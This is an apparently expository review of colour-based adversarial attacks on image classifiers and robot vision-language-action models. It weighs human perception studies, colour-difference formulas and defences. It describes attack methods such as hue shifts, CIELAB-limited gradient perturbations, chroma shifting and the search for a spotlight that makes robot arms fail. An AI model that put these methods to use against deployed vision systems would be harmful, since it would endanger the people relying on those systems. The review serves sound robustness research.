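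Hue-shifted pictures looked more real to participants than pictures from the two more elaborate recolouring attacks, but the comparison favoured the hue shift. Participants saw only pictures that fooled the classifier. The hue shift fooled it on roughly 420 photographs, compared with more than 2,700 for NCF, and many of the 420 may have needed only a mild change. Fazlija and colleagues describe the hue-shifted pictures as greyish. That fits the search method, which allows larger changes in saturation the longer it runs.

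Participants also knew what to look for. The instructions told them to count unusual or unnatural colours as a modification and warned them that indoor lighting can make real photographs look yellow. A leaderboard rewarded correct answers. The ratings therefore show what people notice when they search for alterations, and people looking at photographs casually might notice much less.

Neither these participants nor the workers in the cAdv study said what the pictures showed, so both studies measure only whether people noticed the changes. The literature often doesn't clearly distinguish an unnoticed change from a label error. Bhattad and colleagues write that their attacks "consistently fool human subjects", and Yuan and colleagues describe colour attacks as fooling human eyes as well as networks. In both cases, fooling a person means the person doesn't notice the alteration, and neither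 paper reports that anyone misidentified what a picture showed.

If anything, SCOOTER's low ratings suggest that people still recognised many of the objects. For example, NCF turned a photograph of a green lizard an unrealistic red, and someone who finds a red lizard suspicious has usually recognised the lizard first. But an odd tint over a whole picture would look suspicious even to someone who couldn't make out the object, so the ratings can't replace a naming test.

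### What the equivalence test shows

Fazlija and colleagues used an equivalence test to decide whether an attack was imperceptible. This kind of test starts from the assumption that two averages differ by more than some margin and looks for evidence that they are closer than that, whereas an ordinary significance test starts from the assumption that they are the same and looks for evidence of a difference. The researchers set the margin at 0.2 rating points, treating smaller differences as normal fluctuation, because the average rating of unaltered pictures moved by up to almost 0.2 when they repeatedly drew random groups of 50 participants from the full pool.

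Write Δ for the average rating of unaltered pictures minus that of altered ones. An attack counts as imperceptible if the data rule out both of these possibilities:

- Δ < −0.2 (people rate the altered pictures as clearly more real)
- Δ > 0.2 (people rate the unaltered pictures as clearly more real)

All six attacks failed the equivalence test because the data could not rule out the second possibility. Fazlija and colleagues describe this as statistically significant evidence that people can see the alterations, but a failed equivalence test doesn't show that by itself. A tiny study might find a gap of 0.1 with a standard error of 0.3, so the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.7. It would fail the test because it had too few participants, and the two kinds of picture might still look equally real.

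The size of the gap is what supports their conclusion. For the hue shift it is

0.921 − (−1.063) = 1.984

which is about ten times the margin. The published results also give an idea of the uncertainty. The test that ruled out Δ < −0.2 gave a p-value of about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹, which would require a standard error of roughly 0.13 or less. The true gap is then probably between 1.7 and 2.3, far above 0.2. The gaps for cAdv and NCF are larger still.

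These are averages over many pictures, so some individual pictures may have passed as real even though the attack as a whole did not. An attacker who needs only one convincing picture could make hundreds and pick the best.

### Why the two studies of cAdv disagree

The studies differed in several ways at once:

| | Mechanical Turk study | SCOOTER |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier attacked | ordinary ResNet-50 | adversarially trained ResNet-50 |
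| Photographs | ten classes | nearly all 1,000 ImageNet classes |
| Display | two pictures for three seconds | one picture, no time limit |
| Question | which picture is realistic? | how modified does this picture look? |
| Screening | minimum time | colour vision, practice pairs and attention checks |

The classifier is probably the most important difference. An attack usually has to change a picture more to fool an adversarially trained network. Only 12.5% of Bhattad and colleagues' k = 4 pictures fooled such a network, but SCOOTER's cAdv pictures all had to fool one. Fazlija and colleagues noticed that SCOOTER's pictures had stronger patches of colour than the examples in the original paper. They suggest the tougher classifier as a possible reason, and also that Bhattad and colleagues may have chosen flattering examples. The cAdv settings were otherwise similar, with eight clusters and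 50 hints in both studies.

Even these stronger colours usually failed to fool an ordinary ResNet-50. It correctly named 74.5% of SCOOTER's cAdv pictures and 65.6% of its NCF pictures, though people found most of these pictures suspicious.

The way each study questioned people must also have affected its results. Even very noisy pictures scored 0.332 in the paired test, so SCOOTER's pictures would probably have done better in that test than their ratings suggest. Three seconds is long enough to notice a purple face, but perhaps too short to search two pictures for an odd patch on a wall. SCOOTER gave people more time and told them that odd colours counted.

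SCOOTER's screening may have favoured people who are good at finding edits, since the practice pairs tested that skill, but the effect seems small. When Fazlija and colleagues added seven people who had got only four of the six pairs right, the average rating of cAdv's pictures rose from −1.674 to −1.650.

The two results are therefore compatible. Mild recolouring aimed at an ordinary classifier can escape notice in a quick comparison, while the stronger recolouring needed to fool a hardened classifier looks wrong to people who are searching for it. Nobody has confirmed this by changing one condition at a time. The most useful experiment would run SCOOTER on cAdv pictures made for an ordinary ResNet-50. By the researchers' estimate, paying the participants would cost about £215.

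### Automated substitutes for human viewers

Many papers on recolouring attacks report no tests on people. ColorFool and NCF instead used NIMA, a network trained to predict how people rate the quality of photographs. ColorFool's ImageNet pictures scored 5.23 to 5.24, against 5.23 for the unaltered photographs. NCF's pictures scored 4.94 for technical quality, against 5.03 for the originals. But a heavily edited photograph can still look very good, so a high NIMA score doesn't show that a picture looks real. In SCOOTER, people rated NCF's pictures as the most obviously modified of the six attacks.

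Fazlija and colleagues compared their human ratings with other automated measures, which did little better. When they combined eight measures into one ranking, NCF came first. One of the eight, the Fréchet distance, compares the overall statistics of two sets of pictures, and a lower value means closer to real photographs. It was 147 for NCF and 1,329 for the hue shift. Part of that difference may be due to the number of pictures, because Fréchet distances tend to be larger for small sets and the hue shift had less than a sixth as many pictures as NCF.

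Of the 15 measures tested that compare each altered picture with its original, TOPIQ was the most consistent. Its rank correlation with human ratings was 0.46 for the hue shift, 0.13 for NCF and −0.06 for cAdv, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. The ratings were noisy, which lowers these figures. Each hue-shifted picture had about nine ratings, but each NCF picture had fewer than two. Even so, TOPIQ can't replace a human study of cAdv, because its scores showed no relation to people's ratings of the cAdv pictures.

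GPT-4o, a vision-language model from 2024, came closer. Fazlija and colleagues gave it nearly the same instructions they had given the participants and asked it to rate one picture at a time.

| Pictures | Mean human rating | Mean GPT-4o rating |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.92 to 1.03 | 1.81 |
| Hue shift | −1.06 | −0.91 |
| cAdv | −1.67 | −1.41 |
| NCF | −1.69 | −1.50 |

The unaltered row gives the human averages from the three colour experiments. GPT-4o ranked the colour attacks in the same order as people did and rated about nine in ten of the recoloured pictures negatively. It was less reliable when the changes were subtle. For the attack that sharpens edges and distorts backgrounds, its average rating was +0.50, compared with −0.52 from people. Rating one attack's pictures with the model costs less than $5, so researchers could use a model like this to catch obvious failures without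 paying people to look at them. People would still need to check any favourable ratings.

Newer models might do better, but no published work seems to compare their ratings with SCOOTER's. Researchers also still use the older measures. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026), which presents an attack on vision-language models, assesses "human imperceptibility" with six image-quality formulas. It uses newer models, including Gemini 3 Flash, to judge whether something matches an image, which is a different task from spotting alterations.

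## Colour changes at the limit of what people can see

Recolouring attacks make large, visible colour changes and rely on people accepting the new colours, which SCOOTER's participants mostly did not. Other attackers try to make each change too small to see. They measure changes with formulas that colour scientists fitted to human judgements, because equal steps in red, green and blue can look very unequal. They usually rely on the formula instead of testing whether people can see the changes. The chroma-shift attack is an exception, since its designers asked 77 people to look for the changes.

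### Measuring a colour difference

The simplest formula is the straight-line distance between two colours in CIELAB:

ΔE = √(ΔL² + Δa² + Δb²)

Zhao, Liu and Larson (2019), in *Towards Large yet Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations with Perceptual Color Distance*, show why perceptual colour distance helps. They take a small square of vivid green, (15, 240, 15), and add random noise of up to 15 in either direction to its green values. Then they add the same noise to the blue values instead. Looking at the results themselves, they can see only the noise in the green values.

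On a standard screen, the formula gives very different results for two single changes of 15:

| Change | ΔL | Δa | Δb | ΔE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green value from 240 to 225 | −4.70 | 3.99 | −3.90 | 7.3 |
| Blue value from 15 to 30 | 0.03 | 0.41 | −2.12 | 2.2 |

For the first row, √(4.70² + 3.99² + 3.90²) ≈ 7.3. The largest component is a loss of lightness, because green light contributes most of a screen's luminance. The change in blue hardly affects lightness.

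CIELAB exaggerates differences between vivid colours. A later formula, CIEDE2000, corrects for this. It splits the colour part of the difference into chroma (C, the distance from grey) and hue (H), and scales each part:

ΔE₀₀ = √((ΔL/S_L)² + (ΔC/S_C)² + (ΔH/S_H)² + R)

The S terms depend on where the two colours lie in colour space, and R is a correction that matters mostly for blues. For this green, S_C is about 6, so a change in chroma counts for about a sixth of its CIELAB size. The two differences shrink to about 3.4 and 0.5.

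*Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (2020) gives a rule of thumb for CIEDE2000. People can't see a difference below 1, can see one between 1 and 2 if they look closely, and notice one between 2 and 10 at a glance. By this rule the change in green is obvious and the change in blue is invisible, which fits what Zhao and colleagues saw.

### Attacks that limit the visible difference

Bassett, Graves and Reilly (2020), in *Color and Edge-Aware Adversarial Image Perturbations*, moved the fast gradient sign method into CIELAB. Their Color-Aware attack computes a gradient g for each pixel, with one part for each of the three CIELAB axes, and moves the pixel a fixed distance α along it:

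x* = x + α · g / |g|

The attack can therefore change pixel values by a large amount wherever the change looks small. In a photograph of a dog on grass, it mostly changed the red and blue values of the grass, where green dominates. With a suitable α, it fooled Inception-v3 on all 100 test photographs, even when the target was "coffee mug" for every photograph.

Limiting a change in CIELAB hides it only if the limit is low enough, and the attacker chooses α. Bassett and colleagues could easily see the Color-Aware changes in one of their own examples, in the sky and on the side of a tank. They got better results by multiplying α by a number between 0 and 1 that is high near edges and low in smooth areas. They used NIMA's predicted quality scores to evaluate both versions and did not test either on people. Both versions can also change lightness, so they aren't purely colour attacks.

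Zhao and colleagues, who also made the colour-filter attack, searched by computer for the smallest visible difference that would fool the classifier. While the classifier is still right, their faster method changes the picture to raise the classifier's loss. Once the classifier is wrong, the method reduces the total CIEDE2000 difference from the original until the classifier is right again. It repeats this for up to 1,000 steps and keeps the misclassified picture with the smallest difference.

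They compared this with a similar attack that minimises distance in red, green and blue. Both reached their chosen wrong class on all 1,000 photographs. The new method's largest change to any pixel value averaged 17.0, against 7.6 for the older attack, but its total colour difference was only 57, against 112. The total is the square root of the summed squares over 299 × 299 pixels, so dividing by 299 gives a typical difference per pixel:

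- new method: 57 / 299 ≈ 0.19
- older attack: 112 / 299 ≈ 0.37

Both figures are well below 1, so people might not see either change, though an average can hide a few conspicuous pixels. Zhao and colleagues accept that their method may offer little advantage when perturbations are this small. The difference matters more when the attacker wants the classifier to be wrong by a wide margin. In that case, the two figures rose to about 0.39 and 0.80. Their evidence that people can't see the changes consists of these formula scores and example pictures. They also say that both kinds of attack are poorly hidden in smooth, dull areas, such as a grey wall.

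### The chroma-shift attack and its human test

The attack in *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples by Spatial Chroma-Shift* (Aydin, Sen and colleagues, 2021) separates an image into one luminance channel and two colour channels. Each pixel keeps its luminance but takes its colour from a nearby point, which the attacker chooses using gradients. Along the edge of a red car, for example, a thin strip of grey road might turn slightly red. The attack changes nothing inside an evenly coloured area.

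The attack needs colour in the image, so the researchers left out the 97 of 1,000 photographs that were nearly grey. On the rest, the attack made Inception-v3 give the chosen wrong answer 96.1% of the time. A stricter version, which takes colour from less than a pixel away in each direction, succeeded 86.8% of the time.

The researchers used ten photographs for the human test. Each of the 77 participants saw an original beside a second picture and said, with no time limit, whether the second was the same or slightly distorted. The second picture was the original again, a chroma-shifted version, or a version made by stAdv, an older attack that moves luminance and colour together.

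| Second picture | Participants who answered "same" |
|---|---|
| The original | 87.0% |
| Chroma-shifted | 77.5% |
| stAdv | 50.5% |

People reported no distortion in 87.0% of trials with identical pictures, so the 77.5% for chroma-shifted pictures should be compared with that figure rather than with 100%. If people notice the change in a fraction d of trials and otherwise answer as they do for identical pictures, then 0.775 = (1 − d) × 0.870, so d is about 11%. The same calculation gives about 42% for stAdv.

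Participants therefore usually missed the colour shift, even with the original beside it and as much time as they wanted. They did sometimes notice it, since the gap of 9.5 points is more than four times what chance would typically produce if the answers were independent. The paper reports 1,860 answers in total, although 77 people judging 30 pairs would give 2,310. Ten photographs are too few to show how noticeable the colour shift would be in other kinds of scene.

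This is the best evidence in this group that a change confined to colour can fool a classifier without people noticing it. The participants didn't name the objects, but someone who can't tell a picture from its original has little reason to name the object differently.

In *Adversarial Image Generation by Spatial Transformation in Perceptual Colorspaces*, Aydin and Temizel (2023) later moved the two colour channels of CIELAB in the same way. The attack succeeded 95.7% of the time, and 89.2% of the time when the shifts were less than a pixel. They used image-similarity formulas to compare how visible the changes were.

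### Thresholds on flat patches and in photographs

To measure colour thresholds, an experimenter starts with one colour and changes it in different directions until people notice. On a diagram of colours with equal lightness, the thresholds form a rough ellipse around the starting colour. People can't reliably tell the colours inside this discrimination ellipse from the one at its centre. David MacAdam showed in 1942 that the ellipses differ in size and direction from one colour to another, and CIEDE2000 is a later colour-difference formula meant to allow for this.

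Much of this research used flat patches of colour rather than photographs. People see little fine detail in colour, so pixel-sized colour noise in a photograph can be harder to see than the formulas suggest. In *How Good Are RGB Cameras Retrieving Colors of Natural Scenes and Paintings?*, Linhares, Monteiro and colleagues (2020) also warn that CIELAB suits single colours on a background and may not fully describe differences within a complex picture.

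Variation in the picture can also hide a change. *Effect of the Decrease in Luminance Noise Range on Color Discrimination* reports larger ellipses when brightness varied more across the test pattern. Variation in colour stretches the ellipse in the direction of the variation, according to *Discrimination of spectral reflectance under environmental illumination*. Among leaves that range from yellow to green, a small shift towards yellow should therefore be harder to notice than an equal shift towards purple.

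These effects depend on the colours involved. Hansen, Giesel and Gegenfurtner (2008), in *Chromatic discrimination of natural objects*, found that thresholds for textures and natural objects differed from those for flat patches when the colours were centred on the one the viewer's eyes had adapted to. They found no significant difference for colours centred elsewhere. Hedjar, Toscani and Gegenfurtner (2025), in *Importance of hue*, found that people needed a larger change in chroma to tell three-dimensional objects apart than to tell flat discs apart, but the same change in hue.

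A CIEDE2000 difference of 1 is only a rough guide to what people will see in a photograph. In *Chromatic Illumination Discrimination Ability Reveals that Human Colour Constancy Is Optimised*, people needed a much larger colour change to notice different lighting across a whole scene than the ellipse for flat patches would predict. But Yoonessi and Kingdom (2009), in *Dichoptic difference thresholds for uniform color changes applied to natural scenes*, describe earlier work in which people noticed uniform colour changes more easily in intact photographs than in scrambled ones.

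### Do vision encoders have human-like thresholds?

A vision encoder is a network that turns an image into a list of numbers, called features, for other software to use. In *Do Vision Encoders Exhibit Human-like Color Thresholds?*, Ehab, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues (July 2026) compared the features of about 50 encoders with human discrimination ellipses. They used CIEDE2000 to draw the ellipses around each of 18 reference colours at several levels of chroma, with lightness held constant, and did not test any people.

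Around each reference colour, they sampled 250 colours inside the ellipse and 250 outside it, all within a circle twice as wide as the ellipse is long. They gave each colour to the encoder as a flat patch. Then they measured how closely its features pointed in the same direction as those of the reference colour, a measure called cosine similarity. The 250 most similar colours formed the encoder's own region, which they compared with the human one:

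overlap = colours in both regions / colours in either region

A score of 1 means the two regions are identical. The best encoder scored only about 0.22.

| How the encoders learned | Number | Overlap with human ellipses |
|---|---|---|
| From labelled images | 40 | very mixed; the old VGG16 was competitive with much larger models |
| From images alone | 6 | generally the highest |
| From images with text | 5 | both very high and very low in the ranking; AIM-v2 came first with 0.22 |
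| By compressing and rebuilding images | 1 | weak |

Ehab and colleagues conclude that human-like colour thresholds don't emerge from current training methods. They also see an advantage in learning from images alone, but six encoders are too few to show that convincingly.

The scores are also surprisingly low. An encoder that shares k colours with the human region scores k/(500 − k), so 0.22 means about 90 shared colours. A random set of 250 colours would share about 125 and score about 0.33. It is hard to see why an encoder that treats nearby colours as similar would score lower. The scores would make more sense if the researchers had spread the colours evenly over the circle. The ellipse covers at most a quarter of the circle, so a random set would then score at most about 0.14.

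The method also can't show whether an encoder is more or less sensitive than people, because it always selects the 250 most similar colours, however similar they are. An encoder that barely responded to any of the differences could get the same score as one that responded strongly to all of them. The study therefore compares the shapes of the regions but not their sizes, so it can't compare thresholds, which depend on size.

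### Matching colours to words

A model could do well at telling two greens apart, which is colour discrimination, but badly at choosing a green for the word "lime", which is closer to colour naming, or the reverse. In a 2025 study that Ehab and colleagues describe, Wickramanayaka and Oizumi compared 16 networks with people's judgements of how similar 93 colours look. Only versions of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, reproduced the human pattern in detail. But that study examined the overall arrangement of colours, and a model can place orange between red and yellow without being able to tell two almost identical oranges apart.

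Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Perceptual Alignment by Playing Hues and Cues*, used a board game in which players match words to 480 colours. They collected answers from 325 people and excluded nine who reported colour-vision problems. Each person chose the best colour for each of 15 words from a set of 100. They then had 162 CLIP-type models rank the same colours by how well their features matched each word.

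The models chose similar colours to people for foods and plants, but not for abstract words or references to popular culture. When a word had no obvious colour, the models often chose blue. People's answers depended on culture. Most Spanish speakers chose yellow for "tractor", probably because of a well-known song. A model that chooses red for "tractor" has not misperceived red, so these mismatches are weak evidence of how finely it can distinguish colours.

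Colour can also affect how a model judges the sentiment of text. Ide, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Red, Thinking Bad*, showed four vision-language models pictures of sentences that mixed praise and criticism, and asked whether each sentence was positive (scored 1), neutral (0) or negative (−1). Colouring the positive words green or blue raised the average score of one model, Qwen2-VL-7B, by up to 0.42, and colouring the negative words red lowered it by up to 0.48. Two other models' scores barely changed. The colours were easy to see, so this was a bias in how the models interpreted the text. The researchers did not measure whether people share it.

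*What does an Adversarial Color look like?*, a short 2022 paper, studies attacks on networks that estimate the average colour of an image. The most effective perturbation depended on the network's design and training. Convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image, resisted the attacks better than fully connected ones. A perturbation can also slightly change the true average colour, so a network is wrong only if its estimate moves by more than the average did. The paper tested only simple networks.

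### When a model can separate colours that look the same

A person can't see a change between two colours that look identical to them. A model may still distinguish the colours, because RGB values such as (15, 240, 15) and (15, 240, 30) are different inputs however alike they look. If an attacker makes only such changes to a picture of a frog and the classifier switches from "frog" to "truck", the model is wrong about the object, while the person still sees a frog but misses the alteration.

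*Modeling surface color discrimination under different lighting environments using image chromatic statistics* (Ponting, Morimoto and Smithson, 2023) provides evidence that images can contain colour differences people don't use. The study reused an experiment in which people saw four computer-generated bumpy objects, three grey and one slightly tinted, and picked the odd one out. Networks trained on the correct answers detected much fainter tints than the participants did. Networks trained on the participants' own answers, including their mistakes, had almost the same thresholds as people. The first networks must therefore have used information in the images that people missed or couldn't use. They had trained on this exact task, so an ordinary classifier might be less sensitive.

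In practice, colours called "identical" are rarely impossible to tell apart. A threshold marks the point where people begin to notice a difference reliably, and below it they may still notice one sometimes.

A colour change could also affect people who don't notice it. The two greens send slightly different light to the eye, so the difference may reach the visual system even if the person can't report it. Experiments with small perturbations that mix colour and brightness have found slight biases in people's choices.

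## Recognising objects in wrong colours and under coloured light

In the attack studies, people who judged recoloured pictures mostly said whether a picture looked real or altered, not what it showed. Vision scientists have asked people to name what they see in photographs with the colours removed or reversed, and the wrong colours seem to have reduced accuracy only a little. But these experiments applied one fixed rule to every photograph, whereas an attack searches for the particular colours that make a model fail.

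### Naming objects in grey and in opposite colours

Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, compared people with three networks on twelve kinds of image change, two of which affected only colour. Each photograph appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern for another 200. The noise limits further processing of the picture in the brain, which makes the comparison fairer to networks that pass an image through their layers only once. The observer then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 categories, such as dog, car or chair. Guessing would be right 6.25% of the time, and a missed response counted as an error.

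The networks classified images into 1,000 ImageNet classes, so the researchers added up each network's probabilities for the classes within a category (all the dog breeds, for example) and took the category with the highest total as its answer.

Three people took the greyscale test, one of them an author. Each saw 640 photographs in colour and 640 others in grey. An earlier version of the work, by Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues (2017), *Comparing deep neural networks against humans*, gives the loss of accuracy for each person and for a slightly different set of networks:

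| Observer | Loss without colour (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 0.5 | −2.9 to 3.9 |
| Person 2 | 1.3 | −2.3 to 4.8 |
| Person 3 | 3.9 | 0.1 to 7.7 |
| GoogLeNet | 2.9 | 2.0 to 3.8 |
| VGG-16 | 3.8 | 3.0 to 4.6 |
| AlexNet | 7.7 | 6.6 to 8.9 |

People lost 1.9 points on average, and networks lost 4.8. Only the networks' losses were statistically significant, but each network classified seven times as many photographs as each person, so its loss was much easier to detect. The three people's combined results give an interval of roughly −0.2 to 4.0 points, which includes the losses of GoogLeNet and VGG-16. The test therefore shows that these people depended on colour less than AlexNet did, but it can't distinguish them from the other two networks.

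People and networks both spread their answers almost evenly over the 16 categories, so removing colour did not bias either toward one category.

For the false-colour test, the 2018 team wanted every colour to become its opposite at the same luminance. They converted each pixel to a colour space with one luminance value and two colour values, and reversed the signs of the colour values:

(Y, r, b) → (Y, −r, −b)

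Here Y is luminance, r is the difference between the long-wave and middle-wave cone signals, and b is the difference between the short-wave cone signal and luminance. Greys do not change, because their colour values are zero. The researchers measured the light from their monitor, so the calculation used real luminance rather than an approximation. Only 0.34% of pixel values fell outside the range the monitor could show, typically by about one step on the 0 to 255 scale. This method gives much better control than a hue shift in HSV.

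Six people each named the objects in 560 photographs in true colours and 560 in false ones. Geirhos and colleagues describe both colour changes as comparatively minor and found that people and networks performed about equally well on them, though the paper shows the accuracies only in graphs. People did better than the networks on all ten other changes, which included blur, noise and rotation.

A related team, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, repeated both colour tests with four observers each in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021). They kept the 16 categories, the 200-millisecond exposure and the mask, but showed every observer the same photographs. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026), Xu, Dickens and colleagues pooled 28 human scores from these experiments on photographs that were grey but otherwise unaltered. The average they report corresponds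 to an accuracy of about 89%. People can therefore name most everyday objects without colour after seeing them for a fifth of a second.

This was easier because none of the 16 categories is defined by colour. Kihara and colleagues' ordinary network lost more than 11 points on grey images when it had to choose among all 1,000 ImageNet classes, against 2.9 to 7.7 points for the older networks here. People might also lose more with finer categories. The comparison is also weaker because the photographs came from ImageNet's training set. The networks had already learned from them in their original colours, which could have made their losses look smaller or larger.

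The 2021 team describe their images as non-adversarial. Reversing colours is a drastic change, but it wasn't chosen to make a particular picture look like something else. An attacker could give each photograph the colours that best suggest a wrong class, as cAdv sometimes did. Even complete reversal did little to impair recognition, so the false-colour results make it less likely that such colours would mislead people about everyday objects, but don't rule it out.

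### Whether people and models fail on the same pictures

A person and a network can both be right 90% of the time and still make entirely different mistakes. The 2018 experiment couldn't check for this, because each observer saw a different selection of photographs. With the shared photographs of 2021, Geirhos and colleagues could measure error consistency, which is how much more often two observers succeed and fail on the same images than their accuracies alone would predict:

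κ = (o − e) / (1 − e), where e = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

The observed agreement, o, is the share of images that both get right or both get wrong. Their accuracies are p₁ and p₂, and e is the agreement expected if their errors were unrelated.

Suppose two observers each get 950 of 1,000 images right. Then e = 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905, so they should agree on about 905 images by chance. If 20 of each observer's 50 errors fall on the same images, they disagree on 60 images, so o is 0.94 and κ is about 0.37. If all 50 errors coincide, κ is 1, and if none coincide, κ is slightly below zero.

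The team compared people with 52 models on 17 sets of images. On 12 of these sets, including greyscale and false colour, the best models were more accurate than people but still failed on different images. Across those 12 sets, the errors of more accurate models were no more human-like. The paper gives no numbers for the two colour sets alone. Over all 17 sets, Noisy Student had the highest accuracy, 82.9%, but its error consistency with people was 0.17. CLIP had an accuracy of 70.8% and an error consistency of 0.28.

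Part of the gap on the colour sets may come from how κ is calculated. Suppose a person gets 89% of the images right and a model gets 97%. Even if the person also missed every image the model missed, they would still disagree on 8% of the images, and κ could be at most 0.40. A model that outperforms people therefore can't score as high as two equally accurate people can, so low error consistency on easy colour changes is weaker evidence than it seems that models and people see differently.

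Error consistency also doesn't account for which wrong answer each observer gives. A machine and a person may both misclassify a picture of a dog, with one answering "bear" and the other "chair". Xu and colleagues therefore added misclassification agreement, which measures how often the answers match on images that both got wrong, again corrected for chance. This measure is closer to directional bias. They compared 31 models with the 2021 observers and found that people's failures matched other people's failures better than almost any model's failures did. On mildly degraded pictures, though, several models came close to the human level of misclassification agreement. People and machines apparently mistake some degraded images for the same wrong object.

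Xu and colleagues' reanalysis shows that people and models can share wrong answers, but not that a colour change can cause them. They counted greyscale as undistorted and did not list false colour among their conditions.

### Objects with a typical colour

Psychologists call colour diagnostic when it helps to identify an object. James Tanaka and Lynn Presnell reported in 1999 that colour helped people recognise objects with a strong typical colour, such as bananas, but made little difference for objects such as lamps. Arnaud Delorme and colleagues concluded in 2000 that people and monkeys don't rely on colour when they categorise natural scenes very quickly. The two findings are compatible because an animal in a landscape usually has a distinctive outline and often no single colour.

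Few of the 16 categories in the Geirhos experiments are good for testing the effect of typical colour. Elephants have a typical colour, but it is grey, which neither colour change alters. We can therefore infer little about fruit, vegetables or traffic signs from the small losses in those experiments.

Shape can also affect the colour people see. In a 2006 experiment by Thorsten Hansen, Maria Olkkonen and colleagues, people adjusted a photograph of a banana until it looked grey. They tended to make it slightly blue, as if a truly grey banana still looked a little yellow to them. They recognised the banana without its colour, and knowing that bananas are yellow then influenced how it looked.

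Wrong colours should therefore impair recognition most when an object has a typical colour and an ambiguous shape, as with a lemon turned green. People may need only slightly longer to name a blue banana, because its shape still identifies it. A fair test of colour attacks on people would include both kinds of object and record response times as well as errors, because people may name an object correctly but more slowly.

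### Why a coloured lamp differs from a hue shift

A white shirt reflects yellowish light under an old-fashioned bulb and bluish light in the shade, yet it looks white in both. This ability to see stable surface colours under changing light is called colour constancy. *Human-Aligned Evaluation of a Pixel-wise DNN Color Constancy Model* (Heidari-Gorji, Gil Rodriguez and Gegenfurtner, 2026) gives an account of how it works. Much of the evidence suggests that people use the relations between surfaces, which change little when the light changes. People are often poor at judging the colour of the light itself.

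A simplified calculation with three colour channels shows why those relations help. The light that reaches the eye in each channel is roughly the fraction the surface reflects multiplied by the strength of the lamp. Take a grey card, a yellow banana and a reddish lamp with strengths (1, 0.6, 0.4):

| | Light from the card | Light from the banana | Banana divided by card |
|---|---|---|---|
| White lamp | (0.50, 0.50, 0.50) | (0.80, 0.70, 0.10) | (1.6, 1.4, 0.2) |
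| Reddish lamp | (0.50, 0.30, 0.20) | (0.80, 0.42, 0.04) | (1.6, 1.4, 0.2) |
| White lamp, then a half-turn in hue | (0.50, 0.50, 0.50) | (0.10, 0.20, 0.80) | (0.2, 0.4, 1.6) |

The lamp changes the light reflected from both surfaces but does not change the ratios between them. The hue shift turns the banana blue and leaves the card grey, so the ratios change. No single lamp could do this, because a lamp that left the card unchanged would leave the banana unchanged too. Real lights and surfaces are described by full spectra rather than three numbers, so the ratios are only approximately constant when the lamp changes.

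Colour constancy therefore lets people discount much of the effect of a coloured lamp, but it does not help in the same way with a hue-shifted photograph or with the reversed colours in the 2018 experiment. If people still recognise the objects, they must be using other information, most likely shape and the pattern of light and dark.

### Removing the cues to the lamp's colour

In February 2026, Heidari-Gorji and colleagues compared people with a network while removing the cues that support colour constancy. The human results came from their group's earlier virtual-reality experiments, with ten people in an indoor scene and ten in an outdoor one. Each person memorised a grey lizard under neutral light, spent a minute adapting to a neutral, blue, yellow, red or green light, and then chose which of five lizards matched the original.

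One candidate had the same grey surface as the original. Another sent the eye the same light that the original had sent under the neutral lamp, so it would attract someone who made no allowance for the new lamp. Two had colours in between, and the fifth went past the grey surface in the other direction. The score was

constancy = 100 × (distance from T to the match) / (distance from T to R)

where R is the colour of the candidate with the same surface, T is the colour of the one that sent the same light, and the match is the colour the researchers inferred from a person's choices. If T and R are 20 CIELAB units apart and the match lies 15 units from T toward R, constancy is 75%.

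The network estimated the surface colour of every pixel. The researchers trained part of it on these two scenes with all cues present, so its good performance there is unsurprising. Its responses to missing cues are the real test, because it had not trained on those versions of the scenes. The table shows how many points constancy changed when the researchers disrupted each cue:

| Change to the scene | People indoors | Network indoors | People outdoors | Network outdoors |
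|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lizard sits on a leaf whose colour ignores the lamp | −24 | −17 | −14 | −16 |
| Bright object stays white under every lamp | −8 | 0 | −1 | −11 |
| Extra objects offset the lamp's colour | −23 | −37 | −14 | −64 |
| Recoloured surroundings offset the lamp's colour | −76 | −87 | −73 | −78 |

Recolouring the surroundings impaired both people and the network far more than any other change. When the average colour of the scene no longer changed with the lamp's colour, people lost most of their colour constancy. The network's scores correlated with the average human scores at 0.79 indoors and 0.68 outdoors. The network did much worse than people when extra objects appeared outdoors, although the researchers warn that their scoring method is unstable when the network gives several lizards nearly the same colour.

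These results show that a carefully arranged scene can mislead people about an object's colour, but not about what the object is. Participants chose only between lizards, and someone who picks a bluish lizard as the grey one still knows it is a lizard. Heidari-Gorji and colleagues also cite a 2012 study by Granzier and Gegenfurtner in which people saw the colours of familiar objects as stable even when they could not accurately report the colour of the light. Familiar objects' typical colours may therefore help people judge colour under misleading light.

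### Coloured spotlights and robot control

*Lights, Camera, Malfunction* (Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka, 2026) describes an attack that uses a spotlight to make vision-language-action models fail. These models take camera images and a written instruction and produce movements for a robot arm. The attack varies the spotlight's hue, saturation, brightness value, intensity, height and beam angle, and needs no access to the model's internals. Over 300 trials in a simulator, it searches for a light that makes the arm fail its task and stray far from its normal path.

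In simulation, the model SmolVLA had success rates of 58% to 89% on three groups of tasks, and the most effective spotlights cut these to zero. Randomly chosen spotlights cut them to between 8% and 22%, so much of the drop did not depend on searching for effective spotlights. The spotlights also changed brightness and cast shadows, so the attack does not isolate the effect of colour.

One defence is to vary the colours of the training images at random, across the whole hue circle, so that the model learns not to depend on them. In the simulator, this kept success under attack close to its normal level, but the model had largely stopped using colour. On one group of tasks, it succeeded 89.8% of the time with colour images and 90.5% with grey ones, while the undefended model fell from 89.4% to 10.0%.

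Ignoring colour is harmless when a robot is told to pick up the only ball on the table, but not when it must choose between a red ball and a blue one. When a real robot arm was given that choice, the undefended SmolVLA succeeded in 78.8% of trials under ordinary light, but the version trained with random colours succeeded in only 48.8%. About nine in ten of the latter's failures came from grasping the wrong ball.

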